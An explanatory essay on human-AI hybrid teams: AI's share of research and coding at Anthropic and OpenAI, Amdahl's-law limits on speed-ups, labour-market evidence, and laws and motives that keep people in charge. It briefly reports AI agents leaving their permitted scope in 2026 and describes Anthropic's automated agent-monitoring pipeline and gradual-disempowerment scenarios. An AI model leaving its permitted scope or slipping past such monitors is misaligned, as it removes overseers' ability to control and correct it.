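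Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude is also acquiring this kind of judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whose choice was better. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

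Anthropic picked moments when the researcher did badly, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement overall. In a separate set of 127 moments, the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. A team that always followed Claude would correct many mistakes but also replace many good decisions with worse ones. To gain from Claude's advice, the team has to tell the two kinds of moment apart as they happen, much like the manager choosing between two chess players in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulation.

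### More code than finished work

Output has grown much less than AI's share of the code would suggest. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases, the finished versions that developers publish, by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would now take about twice as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

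Anthropic says that its eightfold rise in merged lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that someone has to check the extra code. When engineers wrote most of it by hand, reviewers could keep up. Now Claude can produce changes faster than people can read them, and the company says that human review has become a new bottleneck. Employees working with Claude also start more projects and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

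AI is taking over part of the checking as well. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all got past Anthropic's existing checks, so the test shows that an AI reviewer can catch some bugs those checks miss. It doesn't show whether the AI could replace human reviewers, because Anthropic did not report how many of the bugs caught by people it would have missed.

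People see even less of what the agents do from moment to moment. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people, or about one for every 2,000 records flagged.

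### Why a large share can mean a modest speed-up

A simple formula explains much of the gap between AI's share of the work and the growth in output. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law, and Anthropic applies the same logic to its own organisation. Let s be the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and k the number of times faster it does that part:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

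Suppose a project used to take 100 days. AI takes over the work that filled 80 of them and finishes it in 8, ten times faster. The other 20 days of work still need people, who are no faster than before. The project now takes 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, a speed-up of 5 times.

| Share of the old working time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Limit if AI is infinitely fast | Human work as a share of the new total time (AI 10 times faster) |
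|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 91% |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 | 71% |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 53% |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 9% |
| 100% | 10 | No limit | 0% |

In the 80% row, people do a fifth of the original work, but that work takes up 71% of the project's new duration. Doubling the AI's speed again would save only 4 of the 28 days, while doubling the people's speed would save 10. Human work becomes the main constraint because AI has taken over so much of the rest.

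With very fast AI, raising the automated share of the work from 80% to 90% doubles the limit on the overall speedup, from 5 times to 10. At 99% the limit is 100 times, and at 100% there is no limit, so the last percentage point matters more than all the others. A company that wants the fastest possible progress therefore has a growing reason to automate whatever its people still do, even if that seems a tiny part of the job.

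Anthropic's 80% of merged code is the wrong value for s in the formula, because writing code is only part of an engineer's work. Suppose an engineer used to spend 30 of every 100 hours writing code and the rest on meetings, design, testing and review. If AI takes over 80% of the writing and does it ten times faster, the 100 hours fall to 78.4, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The 26% from Anthropic's index is wrong for s too, because AI also speeds up work on which it only collaborates.

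Checking the AI's work reduces the speed-up further. If reviewing the AI's part of the 100-day project adds 20 days, the project takes 48 days instead of 28, and the speed-up falls from 3.6 to 2.1.

The formula assumes a fixed project whose steps follow one another. But a researcher can do something else while her agents work, and a company that finishes sooner can take on more. Research may also have to wait for computing power, however fast people and agents work. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since it began counting in January 2025, but notes that its available computing power had also grown a lot.

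### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

Anthropic's staff believe that AI has made them several times as productive. In March 2026, 130 members of its research teams took part in a poll, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. By October, employees using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

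By the formula, a twelvefold gain would require AI to take over at least 92% of a person's former work, even if it did that part instantly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also considered the October answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and a gain for one person does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

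Anthropic's own estimates of its overall speed-up were much lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, AI had made research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In September the company still found no sustained doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, says that the documentation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

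An outside estimate followed on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. On the index of test scores that Anthropic uses, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

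METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the acceleration, and it very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2. AI would then have multiplied the pace by roughly 1.7, far less than the factor of 12 that employees reported.

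This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's statements of August and September, because METR measured how fast test scores were rising, while Anthropic described the speed of its research work. But METR also reviewed the August report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration at the time, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

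The estimate of two is uncertain. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. The tests consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, on which AI is improving fastest, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work.

Outsiders also can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much.

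Employees told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, and that research advanced mostly through people working with it rather than through fully autonomous contributions. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If the pace really has doubled, then, it is mainly because of hybrid teams. However, METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

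### When could the remaining people leave?

A rising AI share shows that a company needs less human time for a given amount of work. In the 100-day example, human time falls from 100 days to 20. We can't tell from the share whether the company then employs fewer people or takes on five times as much work.

An AI share of 80% also doesn't show whether the company could do without the remaining 20 days of human work. If people spend those days choosing the problem and recognising bad results, removing them may leave the project with a great deal of code and nothing worth releasing, which is roughly how Kirgis and colleagues' two cases ended. But if people spend them approving changes that an AI reviewer would judge just as well, they are already nominal members, and the company could remove them with little loss.

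By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than 600 dollars' worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to about 150,000 dollars. The heaviest tenth of users, at more than 7,000 dollars a day, would each exceed 1.7 million dollars a year. An organisation with AI spending this high can still be in the hybrid period under the budget test, and nobody has published what happens to a project when its researchers' salaries are spent on agents instead.

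Anthropic expects the human role to keep narrowing. It thinks that choosing problems and knowing which results to trust may turn out to be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, but it says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce that judgement. The rise from 51% to 64% on the off-course moments supports its expectation, while the 20% on the strong ones shows that the models still had far to go in early 2026.

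There is little evidence to settle this question. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The most useful release would be a comparison of AI agents' work with and without human help. OpenAI already records when its researchers intervene in an agent's work. It could pick some of those tasks at random, let the agents finish without help, and have specialists judge the aided and unaided results without knowing which were which. If the unaided agents did as well, the interventions would no longer be improving the results, whatever share of the work AI was doing.

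## Does a rising AI share push people out?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI may increase demand for software engineers before it replaces them. In February 2026 he told the journalist Ross Douthat that software was already in its "centaur phase". According to Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*, a transcript of the interview, he expects AI to do part of an engineer's job at first, making her more productive. Later it will do everything engineers used to do, and they will move up to supervising it. Eventually, as in chess, it will work without them. He said demand for engineers may rise during the centaur phase, but the phase may be "very brief".

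He gave no number of years, though Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* took him to mean perhaps only a few. He worries most about the speed. People moved from farms to factories to offices over decades or centuries, but he thinks this change is happening within a few years. He still expects jobs to change more slowly than the technology, because banks and manufacturers take time to adopt new tools. He thinks software is changing first because developers adopt new tools quickly, not because AI is inherently better at code.

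Amodei sounded more hopeful at an event in New York in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he was recalling arguments by the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok. Slok bases his on William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. Slok expects cheaper professional work to increase the demand for professionals in the same way. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, agreed with Amodei on stage, saying that capitalist societies are very good at recreating jobs.

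This depends on how much demand grows. If AI lets one lawyer do the work of ten, clients have to buy ten times as much legal work to keep every lawyer employed. If they buy only five times as much, half the lawyers have nothing to do. The comparison with coal also assumes that the service still needs lawyers. More efficient engines could increase coal consumption only because they still ran on coal.

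Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg suggests that he either changed his mind on new evidence or found his gloomier warnings too politically damaging. But Amodei had already said in February that demand might rise for a time. His hopeful and gloomy statements are compatible because the first are about the hybrid period and the second are about what comes after it.

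His record as a forecaster is mixed. Fortune (2026) notes that his early-2025 prediction that AI would write up to 90% of code within six to nine months largely came true at Anthropic. His best-known forecast about jobs, that AI will displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, is too recent to judge.

### Can chess date the process elsewhere?

Amodei put the hybrid period in chess at 15 or 20 years, which roughly matches the tournament record. But chess is a closed game with a fixed goal, and near-perfect play on both sides ends in a draw. Software has no such limit, because customers can always ask for programs that do something new, so its hybrid period could last longer.

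Most jobs also consist of many tasks. Douthat noted that employers still hire radiologists, although AI has been better at reading some scans for a while. Amodei replied that patients may want a human touch. *The Turing Trap* (2022) explains it more simply. A radiologist's job includes twenty-six tasks besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a patient or agreeing on a care plan with other doctors.

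Other differences could shorten the period. Most freestyle players took part for fun and paid their own way, so no employer was checking whether they were worth a salary. AI may also be improving faster than chess engines did. In one case of the model by Amin and colleagues, the hybrid period ends when the AI is 1.5 times as precise as the person. If the AI's precision doubles every four years, it goes from matching the person to reaching that point in about two years and four months. If it doubles every year, this takes about seven months. Chess therefore shows that a hybrid period can end, but it is a poor guide to how long one will last in another field.

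### Complements and substitutes

Whether cheap AI helps or hurts the people who work with it depends largely on how easily one can replace the other. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given amount of each input yields. A common one, with equal weights for human and AI work, is

Y = (½H^r + ½M^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, H the amount of human work and M the amount of AI work. The number r says how easily AI work can replace human work. If r is below zero, the two are complements, so a lot of one is of little use without the other. If r is between zero and one, they are substitutes, and at exactly one they are perfect substitutes. If each side earns what an extra unit of its work would add to output, the human share of the income is

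human share = H^r / (H^r + M^r)

Suppose a company starts with one unit of human work and one of AI work. AI then becomes so cheap that the company uses nine units of it, while the amount of human work stays the same.

| Case | Output | Human share of income | Human income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: one unit of each | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Nine units of AI, complements (r = −1) | 1.8 | 90% | 1.62 |
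| Nine units of AI, substitutes (r = ½) | 4 | 25% | 1 |
| Nine units of AI, perfect substitutes (r = 1) | 5 | 10% | 0.5 |

AI does nine tenths of the work in each of the last three rows, yet people's share of the income ranges from 90% to 10%. People can therefore become more or less valuable as AI's share of the work rises. A falling share of the income doesn't necessarily make people poorer. With r = ½, their share halves but their income doubles, because output quadruples.

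If AI and people are perfect substitutes, human income stays at 0.5 only because the example fixes the amount of AI at nine units. A company that can buy as much AI as it wants won't pay a person more than the AI would cost for the same work. As that cost falls, the person has to accept lower pay or lose the job.

The formula also assumes that human work and AI work stay separate, but in practice AI keeps taking over tasks that people used to do. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines get better at tasks as they gather data. In the model, automation keeps advancing even when tasks are complements. The remaining human tasks become more valuable, but the machines' expansion into new tasks outweighs this, so machine owners receive a growing share of income.

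### Bottleneck tasks

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which one badly done task spoils the rest. It builds on a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the quality of a product is the quality of each of its tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can use the time saved to do the other tasks better.

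Suppose an analyst researches and writes reports that would be worth $400,000 a year if she did both tasks perfectly. She does a task perfectly if she spends all her time on it, but only half as well if she splits her time between the two. Working alone, she produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the full value, or $100,000. The table shows what happens as AI learns to research and later to write, leaving out the cost of the AI.

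| AI's quality at research | AI's quality at writing | Value with her | Value without her | Her contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 360,000 | 0 | 360,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 360,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 360,000 | 324,000 | 36,000 |

While AI can only do research, each improvement makes the analyst more valuable. Once AI can also write, her contribution falls from 360,000 dollars to 36,000, although her own work is as good as before. If she costs 90,000 dollars a year, the company has a reason to keep her in every row except the last. Demand for people can rise until shortly before it collapses, much as Amodei expects for software. Strong demand for engineers today is therefore poor evidence that the hybrid period will last.

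Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable. They conclude that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI overstate how many people AI will displace, because these measures add up tasks as if they were independent. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) presents their paper as another sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That conclusion is reasonable as long as some bottleneck tasks stay human, but the model doesn't predict how long they will.

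The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links, and in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) he expects them to slow AI's effect on economic growth. Under the formula for complements, if a task makes up 2% of the economy's costs and r is −1, even an unlimited supply of it raises total output by only about 2%.

In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) considers what happens once computers can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power grows, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work, because machines are worth most there. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but their wages approach the cost of the computing that could replace them, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

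Jones and Restrepo mostly describe different stages. Jones explains why the last human tasks can hold up progress for a long time, while Restrepo assumes that AI eventually learns them all. They leave open whether AI can learn those tasks, and an economic model can't settle that.

### Does comparative advantage guarantee a place?

Some economists argue that people will always have work, even if AI is better at everything. They rely on the theory of comparative advantage, which explains why a rich country gains from trading with a poorer one that is less efficient in every industry. Amodei has used the same idea to argue that engineers can keep working when AI writes most of the code.

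| Output in one hour | Analyses | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 40 |
| Person | 1 | 8 |

The AI is 20 times as fast as the person at analyses but only five times as fast at letters, so the person should write the letters. In an hour she writes eight, which would have taken the AI 12 minutes. The AI can use those 12 minutes to produce four more analyses, whereas she could have produced only one in her hour.

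So she always adds something, provided that working with her costs nothing. But someone has to explain the task to her, wait for the letters and check them. If this takes 15 minutes of the AI's time for every hour she works, the team loses three minutes an hour. It would be better off without her even if she worked for free. A team gains from keeping a person only if

value of what she adds > her pay + cost of coordinating with her and checking her work

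Her pay can also rule her out. If an hour of the AI's time costs ten dollars, the 12 minutes she saves are worth two dollars, so the team loses money if it pays her more than that. Her help is worth less as AI gets cheaper. Checking may get cheaper too, but with an AI that can do an hour of her work in a few minutes, the team will give up more and more work by waiting for her.

The argument from comparative advantage is stronger for the economy as a whole than for a single team. A person who is a burden to one team can look for work that needs less checking, or sell something directly to other people. As long as computing power is scarce, freeing some of it is worth money. People will therefore probably find something useful to do, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee them a living wage or a place in any given team.

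### Competition between teams

Competition may force a company to replace people with AI even if it would rather keep them. Suppose two firms process insurance claims. One has a person approve each decision and takes three days, while the other lets AI decide, takes an hour and charges less. If customers see no difference in quality, they will move to the faster firm. The slower firm then has to drop human approval or lose its business.

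*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Andrew Critch, 2021) tells a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers make decisions, then let it replace the managers. The automated companies work faster than those with human managers and increasingly trade with one another. People no longer understand what the companies are doing, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In the story, competition is enough to cause this without any single AI planning it.

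Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that AI systems that really did what a company's owners wanted would not lead them into such a disaster. He thought the main problem was AI that fails to follow its owners' intentions. This is a strong objection to the story's ending, but it is less relevant to who does the work, because owners may be happy with a company that makes them rich and employs nobody.

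In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar argument to governments and culture as well as the economy. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. Competition pushes them to replace people with AI where AI does better, which weakens their need to serve people. One objection is that people would still own property and vote, and could use AI to notice the trend and organise against it. Another is that competition is weaker outside the market, since an inefficient government usually survives longer than an inefficient firm. These are reasons to expect the process to be slower or controllable, but individual companies would still be under pressure to replace people.

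Competition doesn't always push people out. If human reviewers catch expensive mistakes, a firm that dismisses them should lose money. A firm can also use AI to do more rather than to employ fewer people. *The Turing Trap* describes replacing people task by task as the easy option, because a company only has to put a machine where a person used to be. But most economic value has come from new goods, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. However, new goods need human workers only if AI can't make them just as well.

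The market can also remove people who are still useful. Suppose a human check costs 100,000 dollars a year and prevents a 5 million dollar loss that would otherwise have a 4% chance of happening each year. The check saves an average of 200,000 dollars a year, twice its cost. But a rival that drops it has about a two-in-three chance of going ten years without an accident, and it can charge less during that time. The more careful firm may have closed by the time the accident happens. People who mainly prevent rare disasters are therefore less secure than their value would suggest.

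### Who has lost work so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for signs of displacement in the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%.

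Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It grew because employers hired fewer young people, while separations fell. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

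The pattern resembles the difference between substitutes and complements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Claude usage records to separate occupations in which AI mostly does the task from those in which it mostly helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group, while overall employment was flat or rising in the second, especially for experienced workers.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work could explain much of this. Jobs that AI can help with can usually also be done from home, and new recruits are harder to train and supervise at a distance. Their study covered 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia up to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they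 tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing also counts against AI as the only explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the economist David Deming says that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

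Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation using Lambert and Schindler's own measure. Before controlling for remote work, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for it reduced this gap only to 15 points. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced it to nine, and a combination of controls reduced it to eight, a gap that could be due to chance. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, controlling for education also hides part of AI's effect.

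The two studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler measure the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count employed people up to mid-2026. Neither study rules out the other's explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that both could be right, because remote work divided junior jobs into separate digital tasks that AI could then take over.

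*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) gives more direct evidence because it studies companies that bought AI tools. It finds that large firms that adopted the tools hired fewer early-career software engineers from outside, without dismissing more people or reducing internal transfers. Other junior technical roles showed no clear change. For experienced workers, the firms changed the skills they asked for more than the number of people they hired. The result applies only to the adopting firms, and the engineers they didn't hire may have found work elsewhere.

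New firms may create some of that work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses American records going back to 1978 to compare jobs at existing firms with jobs at firms that entered later, and argues that job losses show up before job creation. The main sample of Brynjolfsson and colleagues includes only firms that already existed in January 2021, so it may miss some of the new jobs.

So far, companies seem to be shrinking the human side of their teams by hiring fewer beginners, and remote work and AI are both likely causes. The hybrid period may still continue, because an experienced engineer with AI may do better than AI alone or the same engineer with a junior colleague. But if companies keep hiring fewer beginners, there will eventually be fewer people with the experience to judge the AI's work.

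## What could keep people in the team after they stop improving its output?

An employer who cares only about results has no reason to pay someone who no longer improves them. But lawmakers, courts, owners and customers may still want a person there, and so may engineers who don't trust the AI. Their reasons don't depend on synergy, so people could stay in a team after its hybrid period ends. It is less certain that those people would still affect what the team does.

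### Laws that require a person

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, such as systems for choosing between job applicants. Under *Article 14* of the Act, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

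The EU has postponed these duties. According to an annotated version of *Article 14* on a website about the Act, they now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 gives people the power to override an AI but doesn't require them to improve its results. Apart from the two-person rule, it sets no number of overseers. EU or national lawmakers can waive that rule for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the second check disproportionate. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act divides responsibility for reducing automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and those that use it. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but the company using the system decides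 how many cases each of them handles, so an overseer who knows about the bias may still have only 20 seconds per case.

California has a narrower rule about dismissals. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, and they may not use output that the reviewer finds misleading or cannot corroborate.

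The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer looks at the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, so the employer cannot use the output. The reviewer improves the decision because she has a fact that the system lacked. But the law also lets a reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used. A reviewer who checked only the timecards would see the same absences and probably agree.

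The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer might avoid the human check by claiming that the AI was only one of several factors. It also leaves out hiring, promotion and job assignments, which a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered. And although it prevents an AI from dismissing a worker by itself, it doesn't stop a company from replacing its workers with AI. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) describes a companion law, SB 951, which requires more detail in the notices that employers already have to give before mass layoffs. If AI is a substantial cause of the layoffs, the notice must identify the tasks that the company is automating.

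Another new Californian law, AB 1979, protects a human role more directly. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. In the trials with written cases, doctors often rejected correct advice from an AI that did better alone. If they did the same with real patients, the law would keep them in charge, but some accuracy would be lost. Legislators may accept a small loss, but they can change the law if it grows.

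### Someone to answer for harm

When an automated system causes harm, courts and the public look for a person to hold responsible. In American aviation, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that this rule has stayed the same for decades, although the autopilot now controls the aircraft for far more of a flight than the pilot does. As long as the rule stands, an airline needs a pilot even if she flies no better than the autopilot.

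Elish criticizes this kind of arrangement as a "moral crumple zone". A person with little control over a machine takes the blame when it fails, which protects the machine's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside.

Elish gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. But Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, and this aircraft still had the old ones. The autopilot had worked correctly by the certification standards, which only required it to give the pilots a specified amount of time to take over. She cites research showing that people are bad at taking over in an emergency.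 Pilots pay less attention as automation increases, and their skills fade.

The safety driver of an Uber test car had a similar job in 2018, when the car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while that software was driving. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

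Liability can therefore keep a person in the team without giving her much control. It may not keep her there forever, because people can also blame the manufacturer. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its operators could not see the fault, and the blame went to the company that made it. If courts treated AI the same way, teams would not need to keep a person just to take responsibility. Sparrow and Henschke expect something similar in war, where the law would assign responsibility for an AI's decisions to a human further up the chain of command.

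A human backup can also make a system less safe. Google's self-driving programme gave up on using the driver as a backup because it decided it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing back control in an emergency.

### Owners and audiences

Owners have authority over a team even if they are no good at its work. At OpenAI, for example, people still choose what to study and decide whether to release a system. This authority protects the owners and the managers who act for them. It does little for anyone else, since an owner who wants more profit has a reason to shed employees who add nothing.

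Owners might also keep their wealth but lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could still receive income from capital or the state while AI systems made a growing share of economic decisions. An owner whose AI manager sends her 50 proposals a day can reject any of them, but if she understands only a few and has nobody else to run the company, she will probably approve nearly all. She would still be legally in charge, but only a nominal member of her own company. Nobody has yet observed this on a large scale, and an owner who noticed the problem could hire advisers or insist on fewer, clearer proposals.

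Customers may prefer a person. Audiences still watch people play chess, although engines play much better, but those players aren't allowed to consult an engine during the game. The audience's preference has preserved chess between unaided people, which doesn't help keep a person in a human-engine team where the engine finds all the good moves.

Customers' preference for human contact is more likely to keep people in hybrid teams when customers meet those people. If patients want a human touch, as Amodei suggested, a hospital may keep a doctor in the room even when an AI makes the diagnosis. But some patients would accept the AI alone if it were much cheaper. And customers who never see who did the work, as with most software, have little reason to care whether a person was involved.

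### A person as a safeguard

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and testing after incidents in which AI agents left their permitted scope, including one at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were still useful, but the companies gave up some output to reduce the risk.

The same reasoning can justify keeping a person who slows a team down. A score for the quality of an AI's work usually leaves out any damage the AI does elsewhere. Suppose a group of agents produces 25,000 units of work a year, but only 22,500 if a person must approve risky actions. The company would lose the equivalent of 50,000 units in a serious breach, and the person would prevent 60% of such breaches. The table shows expected output after subtracting the average loss from breaches.

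| Annual chance of a breach without her | Agents alone | Agents with her |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24,000 | 22,100 |
| 5% | 22,500 | 21,500 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 20,500 |
| 20% | 15,000 | 18,500 |

She lowers the agents' output in every row, but the company is better off with her if the annual chance of a breach is above about 8.3%.

The company may find it very hard to tell whether it is above that line. The chance of a year without a breach is 95% if the true annual risk is 5%, and 90% if the risk is 10%, so one such year barely helps to tell the two apart. A cautious company might keep her when an optimistic one with the same records might not.

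This reason weakens as AI becomes more trustworthy. It may also weaken if people merely get used to AI, or if a rival does without the safeguard and gets ahead.

### Will people and institutions keep control?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think people will stay in control of AI and, in most fields, keep improving the team's output. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who work with AI. Chess is an exception, in their view, because machines win through speed and the human partner can hardly do better than defer to them. They think such speed doesn't matter in most work.

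They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The AI victory in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 counts against this, but it was only one tournament, and the prediction applied especially to teams of people with simple automated tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI and specifying what it should do. They don't expect people to approve every action, because that would remove most of the benefit of automation. The reviewer would become a rubber stamp, or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They recommend methods that need human attention less often:

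- audits before a company starts using a system and at intervals afterwards
- monitoring that calls in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly
- circuit breakers that stop the system when it crosses a safety limit
- access only to the data and tools that the system needs for its task

Such methods could keep people in control, but perhaps not many. At Anthropic, people already see only a tiny fraction of the records that automated monitoring flags.

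Specifying a task may take more human work than it seems. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that this prompt had grown to many thousands of lines. Google did not clearly define what it counted as human intervention, so outsiders can't tell how much of the project people did.

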